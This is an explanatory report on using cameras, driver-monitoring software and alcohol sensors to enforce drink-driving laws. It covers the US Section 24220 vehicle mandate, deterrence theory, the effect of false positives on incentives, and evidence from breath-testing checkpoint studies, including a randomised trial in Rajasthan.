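# Using Automated Impairment Detection to Enforce Drink-Driving Laws: Deterrence and False Positives

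## The offence, the machines and the steps from flag to charge

Drink-driving is driving with more alcohol in the body than the law allows, or with enough to impair the driving. It remains one of the main causes of death on the road. In the United States, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. That was about 30 per cent of all road deaths, according to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars.

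Police have long found drivers who have been drinking by watching for bad driving, or by stopping cars and breath-testing the driver. Automated impairment detection automates part of this observation, using cameras, radar and other sensors with software that flags drivers who may be impaired by alcohol. A flag is not a breath test or proof of an offence.

Supporters expect these machines to catch more drink-drivers and deter others, while critics expect sober drivers to be stopped by police or have their cars disabled. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much the machines deter drink-driving, so any estimate has to rely on evidence from related measures, such as breath testing and speed cameras.

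### Two offences

Most countries have two drink-driving offences. One is driving over a set BAC, commonly 0.05 or 0.08. The prosecution has to prove the concentration but not that the person drove badly, so someone who drove perfectly at 0.09 is still guilty. The other is driving while impaired. The prosecution has to prove that alcohol, or in many places a drug, had affected the person's ability to drive, and a reading under the limit is not always a defence. In English law, section 5 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 covers driving over the limit, and section 4 covers driving while unfit through drink or drugs.

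A machine that records behaviour measures neither offence directly. If a camera films a car drifting over a lane line, proving the BAC offence from the film requires inferring that the driving is abnormal, that alcohol is the cause, and that there is enough alcohol to exceed the limit. Each inference can fail separately. The impairment offence requires only the first two, but both are difficult. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an early rulemaking notice, states that there is "no clear and consistent engineering or industry definition" of impairment, and that a system which monitors the driver may be unable to reliably distinguish the effects of alcohol from drowsiness.

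### Three families of system

Roadside systems monitor how a vehicle is driven. A camera on a pole, gantry or trailer films the traffic, sometimes with a radar unit that tracks each vehicle's speed and position. Software then scores the driving on cues that patrol officers also learn to look for, such as weaving, straddling a lane line or braking late. One unit covers every passing vehicle, regardless of its age or the owner's wishes. But it observes only a short stretch of road, so a driver who drifts once a minute may well pass through it in a straight line.

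Driver monitoring systems use a camera inside the car, facing the driver, and software that infers the driver's state from the eyes, the face and the way the car is moving. NHTSA found that most of the systems now on sale target drowsiness, inattention and sudden sickness. Developers are trying to extend them to alcohol, using eye glances, facial features and measures such as how much the car's position in its lane varies. This may need no new parts, and *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, a briefing on the US mandate by the American campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), puts the cost of the software update as low as a few dollars a car. An in-car camera can also watch the driver for a whole trip, so it can collect far more data than a roadside unit, but experiments are needed to show whether that makes it accurate.

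Alcohol sensors measure alcohol rather than the driver's behaviour. The main American effort is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS), which NHTSA and a non-profit industry coalition have run since 2008. It has two designs, one that samples the driver's breath and a touch sensor that uses light to measure alcohol through the skin. Both are meant to be passive, which NHTSA uses to mean that they work without any direct action by the people in the car. Ignition interlocks, which some convicted drivers must blow into before the engine will start, are not passive. The DADSS units that several US states have put in their own vehicles are not passive so far either, because they need a breath directed at the sensor. Passive breath sensors can wrongly flag a sober driver who is taking drunk friends home, because the driver shares the air with them.

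### One driver, from flag to penalty

For example, a woman might drive home with a BAC of 0.07 in a country where the limit is 0.05. She drifts over a lane line in front of a roadside camera, and the software scores the car above its threshold. It then flags the car by sending a picture to officers waiting further along the road. Someone may review the footage before anyone acts on it, and can dismiss the flag if the car was only swerving round a pothole.

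An officer then decides whether to pull the driver over. Countries differ on whether a flag alone entitles the officer to do so. At the window, the officer can smell the car and listen to the driver's speech, and may then let her go.

If not, she blows into a handheld screening device. This is the most valuable correction in the sequence, because the device responds to alcohol in the breath rather than to lane position. A sober driver who drifted because his children distracted him blows zero and leaves, some minutes late and perhaps shaken. Our driver fails, and the officer arrests her. At a police station or in a test van, she then gives an evidential sample, either of breath on a larger and more tightly controlled instrument or of blood, to produce the figure a court will accept. Some people who fail at the roadside pass this test, either because the handheld device read high or because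 their bodies have since cleared some of the alcohol.

Prosecutors or police then charge her based on the evidential result. The flag is now relevant only as the explanation for the stop. A court or licensing authority imposes the penalty, typically a fine and the loss of her licence, and she can contest both the measurement and the stop.

These safeguards have two gaps. Drivers the camera does not flag are not breath-tested, so a drinking driver it misses is caught only if a patrol happens to notice. The safeguards also protect against a wrongful BAC charge much better than against a wrongful impairment charge. If a driver's breath test reads 0.02 but the officer still thinks she looks unfit to drive, the case can go on, based on the officer's judgement and perhaps on balance tests. That judgement is not fully independent of the machine, because the officer already knows it flagged the driver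 as likely drunk.

### Alerting police, limiting the car, or penalising

In that sequence the flag only alerted the police, which is how police have used flags in the roadside trials so far. A flag could instead stop the car from starting, slow it down or make it pull over. A government could also post a fine to the vehicle's owner based on the flag alone, as many do for speeding.

The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag triggers. If it alerts police, a sober driver is normally cleared by the screening test. If it limits the car, there may be no second test, and the driver is stranded unless the system allows another try. If it triggers an automatic fine, the error is corrected only after the punishment, and only if the driver appeals. Automatic fines also suit this offence badly. A speed camera measures speed, which the law limits directly, whereas a camera that scores behaviour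 would fine people for driving as if they were drunk without establishing that they were.

### What counts as an error

For the BAC offence, a false positive is a flag on a driver who is under the legal limit. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to flag a driver who is over it. Wrongful arrest and wrongful conviction are separate errors that can occur later in the sequence.

NHTSA's 2026 report defines these errors differently. A false positive is a sober driver whom the system classes as impaired, and a false negative is an impaired driver whom it fails to detect. The two sets of definitions agree on easy cases, such as a sober, alert driver or a visibly drunk one, but differ on harder cases because a driver can be both sober and impaired.

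Suppose a nurse who has drunk nothing is weaving as she drives home after a night shift. Under the legal-limit definition, a flag on her is a false positive. Under NHTSA's wording, the flag is both an error, because she is sober, and correct, because the agency's 2024 notice treats drowsiness as a form of impairment. She may be as dangerous as a drunk driver, and an officer who stops her may save her life. Whether a driver is drowsy or drunk still matters for what happens next because, as NHTSA pointed out in the same notice, an alert may restore a drowsy driver's attention but may do nothing to sober up a drunk one.

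Where the blood alcohol limit is 0.05, a flag on a driver at 0.04 is a false positive, even though the alcohol may well have affected him, because impairment can begin below the legal limit. At 0.06 he would count as a correct detection, though probably no camera could detect the difference. A driver at 0.06 is over the limit in a country that sets it at 0.05 but not in one that sets it at 0.08, so the same machine watching the same drivers will have different error rates in the two countries.

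When a flagged driver has taken a sedating prescription drug but no alcohol, her breath test reads zero and the flag is recorded as a false positive for drink-driving. If the drug has made her unfit to drive, she may still be committing the impairment offence, but whether anyone finds out depends on whether the officer tests for anything besides alcohol. NHTSA left drugs out of its 2024 notice, citing immature technology and a lack of testing protocols.

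In the reverse case, a practised drinker at 0.10 BAC holds his lane and keeps his speed. He has still committed the BAC offence. A system that monitors driving behaviour has little to detect and misses him, whereas a working breath sensor would not. Someone who defines impairment by performance could argue that this is not a miss, since he was driving normally, but it is one under the legal-limit definition.

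The legal limit is a better standard for enforcement than impairment because an officer can check it on the spot with a breath test, but cannot check impairment in the same way. Under this standard, some drivers counted as false positives should not have been driving, so a raw count of false positives overstates the number of pointless stops.

### Section 24220, the American mandate

The most ambitious plan for these machines is in a US law. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, enacted on 15 November 2021, orders a federal safety standard that would require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. In line with the two offences, the technology can passively monitor the driver's performance to identify whether the driver "may be impaired", passively detect a BAC at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must then prevent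 or limit the operation of the vehicle. Under the performance option, driving could therefore be prevented or limited on a finding that the driver "may be impaired", which is only the standard of proof for a flag.

Congress set a three-year deadline for the standard, which passed in November 2024. The transport secretary can extend it to as late as November 2027 if a standard cannot yet meet the general requirements of vehicle safety law. NHTSA has so far published only the January 2024 notice, in which it asked questions but did not propose a rule. The notice drew more than 3,000 comments.

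In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA said it had found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, and it judged the error rate of current technology around the legal limit to be unacceptably high. US vehicle standards also need an objective test, so that a manufacturer can know in advance whether a car will pass. For breath sensors, the agency has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's exhalation. Testing a driver monitoring system would need similar tools to imitate a drunk person's eyes and steering, and those do not exist yet.

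Another open question is what the car should do when it detects impairment. NHTSA thinks that keeping a parked car parked would probably be effective, but that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. This is a particular problem for driver monitoring, because a system that relies on steering and lane position has little data until the car is moving. The law requires each annual report to include an anticipated timeline for the standard, but the section with that heading in the 2026 report gives no date.

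MADD says the technology "already exists today". It cites designs and announcements: the DADSS breath design that carmakers received in 2025, an alcohol feature that the supplier Seeing Machines unveiled that September, and a contract to put a system from another supplier, Smart Eye, in two Japanese models in 2028. NHTSA applies a stricter test, which requires a product in a production car with independently verified accuracy. No product passes that test yet, although the 2028 date suggests that the first is not far off. Carmakers also have reasons to adopt the technology without a rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, plans to include impairment features in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and Europe's main crash-rating programme was due to start giving points for impairment detection in mid-2026.

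Opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch" and have tried to stop it in several ways. In January 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican, proposed banning any spending on Section 24220. According to CBT News, a motor-trade outlet, he argued that the systems could mistake safe drivers for impaired ones and disable their cars in dangerous conditions. The House rejected his amendment by 268 votes to 164, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). In May, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) proposed adding a one-sentence repeal to the House's new highway bill. The full House never voted on that bill, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before Democrats take control of the chamber in January.

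The opponents did better in June. The House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment by two Republicans and a Democrat that denies money for the rule and says only that the transport secretary "may study" the technology, as MADD (2026) reported with dismay. Hours later the committee cleared the spending bill that contained it by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). In July another Republican, Scott Perry, was promoting a separate bill to repeal the mandate, the subject of McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

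None of this had become law by the end of November. Congress had not finished its annual spending bills, and a stopgap was funding the government until 11 December (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). So the mandate stands, but its original deadline passed two years ago and there is no proposed rule.

MADD is correct that the law does not authorise the government to shut down cars remotely or to track them. Massie's complaint still holds, however, because the law does require a car to be able to restrict its driver based on its own reading, which can be wrong.

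### Preventing a trip and punishing one

MADD also insists that the mandated technology is "not a tool for law enforcement", and it rejects any system that would give police access to the data. If Congress and NHTSA keep to that, Section 24220 would supply no flags to police and lead to no charges. The technology would prevent or shorten drunken trips whether or not the driver expected to be caught, even if the driver was too drunk to think about penalties.

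Each mistake under that approach does more harm to a sober person, and the approach affects a different group of people. Courts impose interlocks on convicted drivers, while the mandate would subject every buyer of a new car to automated checks. It would do nothing about cars already on the road, so its benefits would arrive slowly as owners replaced them. A roadside camera can flag older vehicles now, but it helps stop only the trips that police can intercept, and it deters other drivers only if they hear about it and think the risk of a stop is high enough to matter.

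## What deterrence theory predicts

The idea that a penalty deters only people who expect it is centuries old. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that people fear a mild punishment they cannot escape more than a harsh one they might escape. He thought a punishment was sufficient if its harm to the offender outweighed the expected gain from the crime, after allowing for the chance that the punishment never comes. He called anything harsher tyrannical. He also wanted punishment to come quickly, so that thinking of the crime would bring the penalty to mind.

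Criminologists now call these properties certainty, severity and celerity. Jeremy Bentham turned them into rules for lawmakers in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He argued that offenders usually see the profit of a crime as more certain and more immediate than the punishment, so a less certain or slower penalty has to be heavier. If the crime is plainly a habit, the penalty should also cover the times the offender probably got away with it. By that rule, the penalty for a drink-driver whom police catch once in several hundred drunk trips should cover all of them.

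Deterrence theory distinguishes general deterrence, the effect of a threatened penalty on the public, from specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the person who receives it. Police breath testing relies almost entirely on general deterrence. According to *Strategic principles of drink driving enforcement*, an Australian research review, random testing catches few drink-drivers per hour because few drivers on the road are over the limit, so specific deterrence adds very little. A camera that picks out likely drink-drivers should catch more per hour, but most of its value would still have to come from deterring drivers whom police never stop.

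### The basic inequality

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice. People offend if they expect to get more out of it than out of their other options. In its simplest form, a person offends when

B > p × C

where B is the benefit of the offence, p is the chance of punishment and C is what the punishment would cost that person. For someone leaving a bar, B might be the $20 that a taxi would cost, and C would include the fine, the loss of the licence and the shame. If p is 1 in 1,000, driving home pays unless C is more than $20,000.

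Becker's full version uses expected utility, which allows for people's attitudes to risk:

EU = p × U(Y − C) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is everything the person gains from the offence, in money or satisfaction, and U is the value the person places on it. In this version, a rise in p and an equal percentage rise in C can have different effects. Becker showed that certainty matters more than severity if offenders like risk, and severity matters more if they dislike it. Judges have long believed that certainty matters more. If they are right, Becker's model implies that offenders like risk.

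The model also implies that if offenders respond only to p multiplied by C, a state can save money by catching fewer people and punishing them harder, since police cost money and heavier penalties can cost little. Drink-driving reforms have tested the effect of harsher penalties. In *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, H. Laurence Ross (1981) reviewed evaluations of new laws and police campaigns in Scandinavia, Britain, France, Australasia and North America. Changes that promised more certain punishment, with or without more severity, almost always reduced serious crashes at first. Changes in severity alone had no visible effect. In some places harsher penalties seem to have made punishment less certain, as offences went unrecorded or arrests moved into other categories.

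The chance of punishment is the product of several chances, including the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime in general, concludes that the chance of arrest accounts for most of the deterrent effect. Nagin's explanation does not require offenders to love risk. An arrest can lose people the respect of friends and family, and perhaps a job, whatever sentence follows, so much of C comes with the arrest itself. The arrest must still lead to something unpleasant, but it need not be drastic. In one randomised trial that he cites, the threat of a short spell in jail was enough to make many people pay overdue fines.

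There is much less evidence on celerity, the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. But Ross found no drink-driving reform that had changed the speed of punishment without changing something else, and Nagin doubts that even the theory is clear, because a person might sensibly prefer to get a licence ban over with. For this offence, the case for automated detection must therefore rest on certainty, especially the chance of arrest.

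### How much certainty one site adds

Suppose that 1 per cent of trips pass a roadside camera site, that the system flags 60 per cent of over-limit drivers, and that police intercept half of the drivers it flags. The chance that a drink-drive trip ends in a failed breath test at that site is

0.01 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.003

or 0.3 per cent, about 1 trip in 330. The 60 per cent is only a convenient assumption, and experiments have to supply the real figure.

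Ross collected estimates of the chance of arrest for drink-driving under ordinary policing. One was between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 offences, a range that covered both routine patrols and a special enforcement programme in Kansas City. Another was about 1 in 2,300 impaired trips, almost the same as the chance of a crash. These are American figures from the 1970s, and today's odds may be quite different. The camera site would make arrest nearly eight times as likely if the existing chance is 1 in 2,300, but if it is 1 in 200, the site would add rather less than the patrols already provide.

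By Becker's inequality, a driver who saves a $20 taxi fare at a 0.044 per cent chance of punishment comes out ahead unless the penalty costs more than about $45,000. With the site added, the chance rises to about 0.34 per cent and the break-even penalty falls to about $5,800, which is much closer to what a conviction and a lost licence might cost.

However, a driver's chance of getting caught can differ widely from the average. A driver whose route home passes the site has a 30 per cent chance of getting caught on every drunken trip, while a driver who lives on the other side of town has none. If the site never moves and people know where it is, the first driver can take another road.

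The share of flagged cars that police intercept also depends on how many officers are available. Suppose the system flags 40 cars in an evening and the patrol has time to stop 20. If a better camera raises sensitivity from 60 to 90 per cent, and its flags, both correct and mistaken, rise to 60, the patrol can still stop only 20, which is now a third. The better camera does not change the result, because the number of officers limits the stops, and 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.50 and 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.33 both come to 0.3 per cent.

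Doubling the patrol in the original case would double the chance to 0.6 per cent. Better software would do the same if 20 of the first 40 flags were on sober drivers and the software removed them. When officers are scarce, the hit rate is therefore the useful measure of accuracy, because each false positive uses up a stop that could have gone to a drinking driver.

Becker expected new technology, such as fingerprinting and computer control, to make convictions cheaper. But he also cited an estimate that wages made up 85 to 90 per cent of police costs, and a camera that relies on a patrol down the road still requires paid officers. Police already have to plan breath testing around scarce patrols. Yu, Moylan and colleagues (2024), in *Scheduling optimisation of alcohol test sites*, built their scheduling model around limits on the number of sites a day, the length of each session and the total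 hours of testing. They cite a South Australian finding that targeted testing caught 29 drink-drivers per 1,000 tests, compared with 5.7 for other testing. Camera flags could make targeting more precise by selecting individual cars rather than places and times.

### When the innocent can be punished too

Becker's simple inequality leaves out innocent people who are punished. He noted in a footnote that one could add the costs of arrests and trials that end without a conviction, and economists of law have since worked out how mistaken punishment affects incentives.

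Suppose the authorities punish a guilty person with probability s and an innocent one with probability f, and that the penalty costs C either way. An offender gains B and expects to lose s × C. A law-abiding person gains nothing from the offence and still expects to lose f × C. Offending therefore pays when

B > (s − f) × C

Misses lower the probability that a drunk driver is punished (s), and false positives raise the probability that a sober driver is punished (f), so both errors weaken the incentive to obey. If the two probabilities were equal, no penalty, however large, would deter anyone, because staying sober would not reduce the chance of being punished.

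Suppose a city sends a $5,000 penalty to every driver flagged at the camera site. A perfect system would catch every over-limit driver who passed, which is 1 per cent of drink-drive trips, and would give drivers an incentive worth $50 a trip to stay sober. With 60 per cent sensitivity, the incentive falls to $30. If the system also flags 10 per cent of under-limit drivers who pass, f is 0.1 per cent and the incentive falls to $25, because sober drivers would pay an average of $5 a trip in mistaken penalties.

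A breath test changes this. Let s and f now stand for the chances that police stop a guilty and an innocent driver, and let c be the cost of a stop in time and annoyance. If the breath test is reliable, only the guilty driver pays C, so offending pays when

B > s × C + (s − f) × c

False positives now affect only the second term, which is tiny because c is tiny. If officers intercept half the flagged cars, f is 0.05 per cent, and if a stop costs a sober driver $20, the expected cost is one cent a trip instead of $5. The incentive to stay sober is then just over $15. Automatic penalties give a larger incentive, $25, because they don't need a patrol to intercept the car, but they also fine sober people. With a breath test between the flag and the penalty, false positives weaken deterrence mainly by taking up officers' time.

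The formula also assumes that the choice is between driving drunk and driving sober. For someone choosing between the car and a taxi, f hardly matters, because a taxi passenger can't be flagged. In that case, false positives make all driving slightly less attractive, including sober driving.

False positives could also be concentrated among drivers who have had one or two drinks but are still under the limit. The extra stops would then discourage moderate drinking before driving too. Allsop (2020), in *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving*, suspects that a similar effect has helped existing limits work, because many law-abiding drinkers overestimate how close they are to the limit and stop early. Whether this is a benefit or an intrusion depends on where one thinks the legal limit should be.

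### What drivers think the odds are

Drivers do not know p, so they act on a guess, which may be far too high or too low. Enforcement deters them by influencing that guess. In *Policing the drink driver*, Homel (1986) modelled how police activity and publicity affect drivers' behaviour, and tested the model with two surveys taken within four months of the start of random breath testing in New South Wales in December 1982. His researchers re-interviewed 185 drinking motorists after six weeks. The model held up well for the short term, but Homel concluded that deterrence is unstable and depends mainly on continuous, visible police enforcement.

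The clearest figures on perceived risk come from roadside surveys of night-time drivers in Adelaide in 1987, 1989 and 1991. Moore, Barker and colleagues (1993), in *The effect of random breath testing on perception of likelihood of apprehension*, found that about 25 per cent of drivers each year thought people who drove over the legal alcohol limit were likely to be caught. Men and drivers under 30 were less likely to think so, while drivers who had encountered a breath-testing operation, especially recently, were more likely to. If the true odds in Adelaide were anything like the American ones, the drivers who expected offenders to be caught greatly overestimated the risk, which helped the police deter drink-driving.

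Drivers who thought arrest likely were also less often over the limit when the researchers tested them. This fits deterrence theory, though a survey cannot rule out that cautious people both drink less and expect to be arrested. Most of the drivers who thought detection unlikely also said they would be unlikely to drink and drive. Fear of the police is evidently not the only reason people avoid drink-driving, and a better camera would not change the behaviour of drivers who already avoid it.

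Drivers notice how police behave. Yu and colleagues report that in New Zealand surveys in 2016 and 2020, drivers correctly named 10 p.m. to midnight as the time they were most likely to be breath-tested. Perceived risk is lower for cannabis, which police find harder to test for at the roadside. Boicu, Al-Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward driving after cannabis use*, reviewed 31 studies that addressed perceived risk. In 25 of them, people rated the risk of arrest or penalty for driving after cannabis as low to moderate, especially compared with driving after drinking.

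However, people may not change their behaviour when their estimate of the risk changes. Tyler cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variance, and a review that judged the link between perceived risk and crime modest or negligible. Nagin describes a survey in which young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but there was no convincing sign that they then offended less. Drink-driving may be more responsive than car theft, since many drinkers have an easy alternative, but these results are a reason not to assume that each rise in perceived risk brings an equal fall in offences.

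The Adelaide finding on exposure implies that a camera's false positives might raise sober drivers' estimates of the risk, because a driver whom police stop after a flag has just had a recent and memorable breath test. A drinker who passes the same camera without being stopped has reason to lower that estimate. Drivers may also not notice a small unit on a pole as they would a line of police cars, so police would have to advertise the system or make the stops visible.

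### Drinkers and calculation

One objection to deterrence theory is that drunk people do not calculate. Ross and LaFree describe a long rivalry between the view that offenders weigh advantages and disadvantages and the view that biological, psychological or social forces drive them. Drunkenness would seem to support the second view. Bentham answered an eighteenth-century form of the objection, that "passion does not calculate", by saying that everyone calculates, some less exactly than others. Becker likewise said that his approach requires only that offences become less common as the expected penalty rises, not that people have perfect knowledge or calculate at lightning speed.

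A better reply is that people often make the decision that matters, whether to take the car to the bar, while sober. By closing time the car is already there, and taking a taxi is less convenient than driving. Allsop observes that drink-driving policy has to influence people hours before they drive. Yu and colleagues cite research finding that drinkers who saw a breath-testing site early in the evening, on the way to a venue, reconsidered whether to drink and drive.

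This reply works only for people who plan. It also implies that the threat has to be visible early in the evening, when a camera looking for weaving has little to detect. Someone who never meant to drink, or who decides to drive at midnight after six beers, is harder to deter. Such a driver also faces a higher risk of death and drives anyway. Ross explains this by the tiny chance of dying on any one trip, since people dismiss very unlikely events however bad they are. The same reasoning explains why severe penalties alone have failed to deter drink-driving.

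### Dependent drinkers

Some drink-drivers are dependent on alcohol, and for them the benefit of drinking may be so large that no realistic p × C outweighs it. They may also have lost the ability to plan ahead to avoid driving after drinking. Ross replies that the campaigns he reviewed reduced crashes even though many drink-drivers may be problem drinkers. That doesn't show the campaigns deterred dependent drinkers, because total crashes could also fall if only social drinkers stayed home. Ross himself says that researchers had not established how much each group contributes to crashes.

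If dependent drinkers are deterred less than others, they will make up a growing share of drink-drivers as enforcement improves. A flag would then be useful mostly for detecting them, so that measures that do not depend on fear could follow. Ross calls this incapacitation, and gives licence suspension as an imperfect example, since a person can drive without a licence. Allsop credits rehabilitation courses and alcohol interlocks with reducing reoffending among convicted drivers. But a camera that scores driving tends to miss practised drinkers, who may be the same people threats do not deter.

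### Learning the true risk

The best-supported objection is that drivers learn their actual risk of being caught. Ross found that in country after country, serious crashes fell after a heavily publicized new law, then returned to their earlier trend within months or a few years. Britain's 1967 breath-test law had the largest well-documented effect, but that faded too. Ross, McCleary and Epperlein's *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France* found a notable but temporary effect from a similar law that France adopted in July 1978.

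Ross thought that publicity made drivers greatly overestimate the chance of arrest, and that experience then corrected them. This explains why, in the British and French records, the deterrent effect declined even while the real chance of arrest was rising. He admitted that his interpretation was speculative, because hardly anyone had surveyed drivers' perceptions before and after a new law. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, a later randomised trial of sobriety checkpoints in Rajasthan, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) found clear evidence that drivers learn about enforcement and adjust to it.

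Automated detection looks especially prone to this. People who hear about cameras that can spot a drunk driver would probably assume that the chance of getting caught on any one trip is far higher than 0.3 per cent. Someone who drives drunk twice a week, or about 100 times a year, would have a 74 per cent chance of going the whole year without failing a breath test at our imaginary site. Most such drivers and their friends would learn that the cameras rarely get anyone caught.

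Learning weakens deterrence only when drivers find that the risk of arrest is lower than they thought. Under the old odds of 0.00044, the same driver had a 96 per cent chance of getting through the year without an arrest, so drivers who learned the real odds had good reason to relax. If police raise the real chance of arrest and keep it up, drivers would learn from experience that the threat is genuine. Ross proposed this as the crucial experiment, in which police would raise the real certainty of arrest as far as money and politics allow and hold it there for a long time to see whether the effect still fades. He doubted that governments would pay for it and worried about the surveillance it might require. Cameras lower the cost of watching the road, but police would also have to move them around and keep enough officers on hand to stop the cars they flag.

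## What field studies of police breath testing found

Police have often tried to raise the risk of arrest without automation, by running checkpoints or adding patrols, and researchers have measured how crashes changed. These studies are the closest available evidence on whether automated flags would deter drink-driving. Few places measure how many drivers are over the limit, and crash records often omit alcohol, so many researchers count night-time crashes instead.

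### Checkpoints in richer countries

Erke, Goldenbeld and Vaa (2009), in *The effects of drink-driving checkpoints on crashes*, pooled earlier evaluations and estimated that checkpoints reduce crashes involving alcohol by at least 17 per cent, and all crashes by about 10 to 15 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even if alcohol played a part in a third of all crashes, a 17 per cent fall in those crashes would reduce the total by less than 6 per cent. Either the true fall in alcohol crashes is much larger than 17 per cent, or checkpoints also make sober drivers more careful, or some of the improvement attributed to checkpoints had other causes.

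The last explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because studies with a control group found smaller reductions than studies without one. The effect was strongest in the first six months, and Ross found similar fading after new drink-driving laws. Checkpoints in Australia, where police breath-test every driver they stop, worked better than those elsewhere. Erke and colleagues thought that testing everyone might make checkpoints more effective, but Australia differs from other countries in many ways, so a comparison between countries cannot isolate the reason.

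American reviews also found that checkpoints work, but the estimated effect has shrunk. In 2001 the Community Guide, a US series of public health reviews, reported median falls in crashes likely to involve alcohol of 20 per cent for selective breath testing and 18 per cent for random breath testing. *Publicized Sobriety Checkpoint Programs* (Bergen, Pitan and colleagues, 2014) updated the review with 15 later evaluations, 14 of which covered American checkpoints with selective testing. Ten evaluations measured deaths in crashes that involved a driver who had been drinking, and the median fall was 8.9 per cent. Deaths fell in eight of the ten, but rose by 1.8 per cent in the District of Columbia and by 10.7 per cent in Maryland. The evaluators reported a clearly statistically significant fall only in Connecticut and West Virginia.

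The two medians are not strictly comparable, since the later one counts only deaths. Bergen and colleagues also gave reasons to expect smaller effects from later programmes. Checkpoints were no longer news, so they got less free coverage, and drink-driving deaths had already fallen far. By the 2000s, the comparison areas also often ran their own patrols and saw the same national advertisements, so the studies measured only what the extra checkpoints added. Any future trial of roadside cameras will have the same problem if drivers in the comparison towns hear about the cameras.

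The evidence on publicity is mixed. Erke and colleagues found no sign that paid publicity made checkpoints more effective. Five of the evaluations that Bergen and colleagues reviewed measured public awareness, and the three with the largest gains in awareness also had the largest falls in deaths. Bergen and colleagues noted that five evaluations are too few to settle the matter.

Small checkpoints can be worth running. Two rural counties in West Virginia held weekly checkpoints with only three to five officers each, and the share of night-time drivers at or above 0.08 fell by 64 per cent relative to two other counties, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Small checkpoints cost about $400 each, compared with $1,470 to $3,445 for ordinary ones. However, all the programmes in the updated review ran for months or years, and The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired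 Driving* warns that the results may not apply to a few checkpoints over a short period.

### The Rajasthan trial

Most of these studies compared places that chose to run checkpoints with places that did not. A police force may start a campaign just after an unusually bad year, and crashes would probably have fallen anyway. Random assignment removes this problem. Banerjee and colleagues knew of no randomised trial of sobriety checkpoints before their own, which they ran with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan.

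After a pilot with 40 police stations in autumn 2010, the main trial covered 183 stations from September to November 2011. The researchers randomly chose 123 of these to hold checkpoints and used the rest as controls. Checkpoints ran from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. on one, two or three nights a week, also chosen at random. Some stations always used the site that the local police chief considered best for catching drunk drivers. Others rotated at random among the chief's three best sites, although the third usually had far less traffic.

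Rajasthan had almost no drink-driving enforcement before the trial. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw police running a checkpoint on only seven. Penalties were fairly light. Police held the vehicle until the driver had been to court, where the maximum fine for a first offence was about $50, and nobody in the data went to jail.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, night accidents fell by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent relative to the controls over the campaign and the 90 days after it, with about 70 deaths averted. Banerjee and colleagues attribute these figures to rotating checkpoints alone in their abstract, but in their results the figures cover stations with rotating and fixed checkpoints. The same is true in *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial. At stations with rotating checkpoints,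 night accidents fell by 29 per cent and night deaths by 30 per cent. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

The arrest records suggest that this was because drunk drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. These were at the best sites, so they should have caught more drunk drivers than the rotating ones. At stations with one checkpoint a week, they did so in the first two weeks, but at stations with two or three a week they had already lost this advantage. The number of drunk drivers caught per night kept falling at fixed sites as more checkpoints were held, but not at rotating sites. Accidents around the fixed sites did not fall significantly, so many drunk drivers had probably changed their route and kept driving drunk.

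The researchers then tested whether drunk drivers had moved to other roads. In the week after the main campaign, they asked every station, including the controls, to hold one last checkpoint at its second-best site, where fixed stations had never checked, and to stop vehicles at random or at set intervals. At the 109 stations that did so, police found 67 per cent fewer drunk drivers in campaign areas than in control areas. The fall was also significant at the fixed stations. If drunk drivers had simply moved to the next road, police should have found more of them there.

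To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which drivers form beliefs about each road and update them when they meet the police. In the model, a driver who met a checkpoint on the main road assumed that the second road was risky too, but expected almost no police on the third. Drunk drivers at fixed stations therefore moved to the third road. At rotating stations they met checkpoints there too and soon learned that it was also risky. The move to the third road is an inference, because nobody tested drivers on that road at the fixed stations. The model also did not reproduce the advantage of rotation in one version of the accident analysis.

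The effect wore off slowly once the checkpoints stopped. At the estimated rate, it would have taken 91 days to disappear. Drivers could not easily tell that a rotating campaign had ended, because meeting no police on a given night was normal during the campaign too.

The trial has weaknesses that random assignment does not fix. Daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent at the rotating stations, perhaps because determined drinkers started earlier, and the pooled effect was not significant when the researchers combined day and night. The accident records do not show whether anyone had been drinking. The trial was registered in August 2017, more than five years after the fieldwork, so readers cannot use the registry entry to check which comparisons the researchers planned before seeing the data. Because Rajasthan began with almost no checks, a city that already breath-tests many drivers should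 expect a smaller effect.

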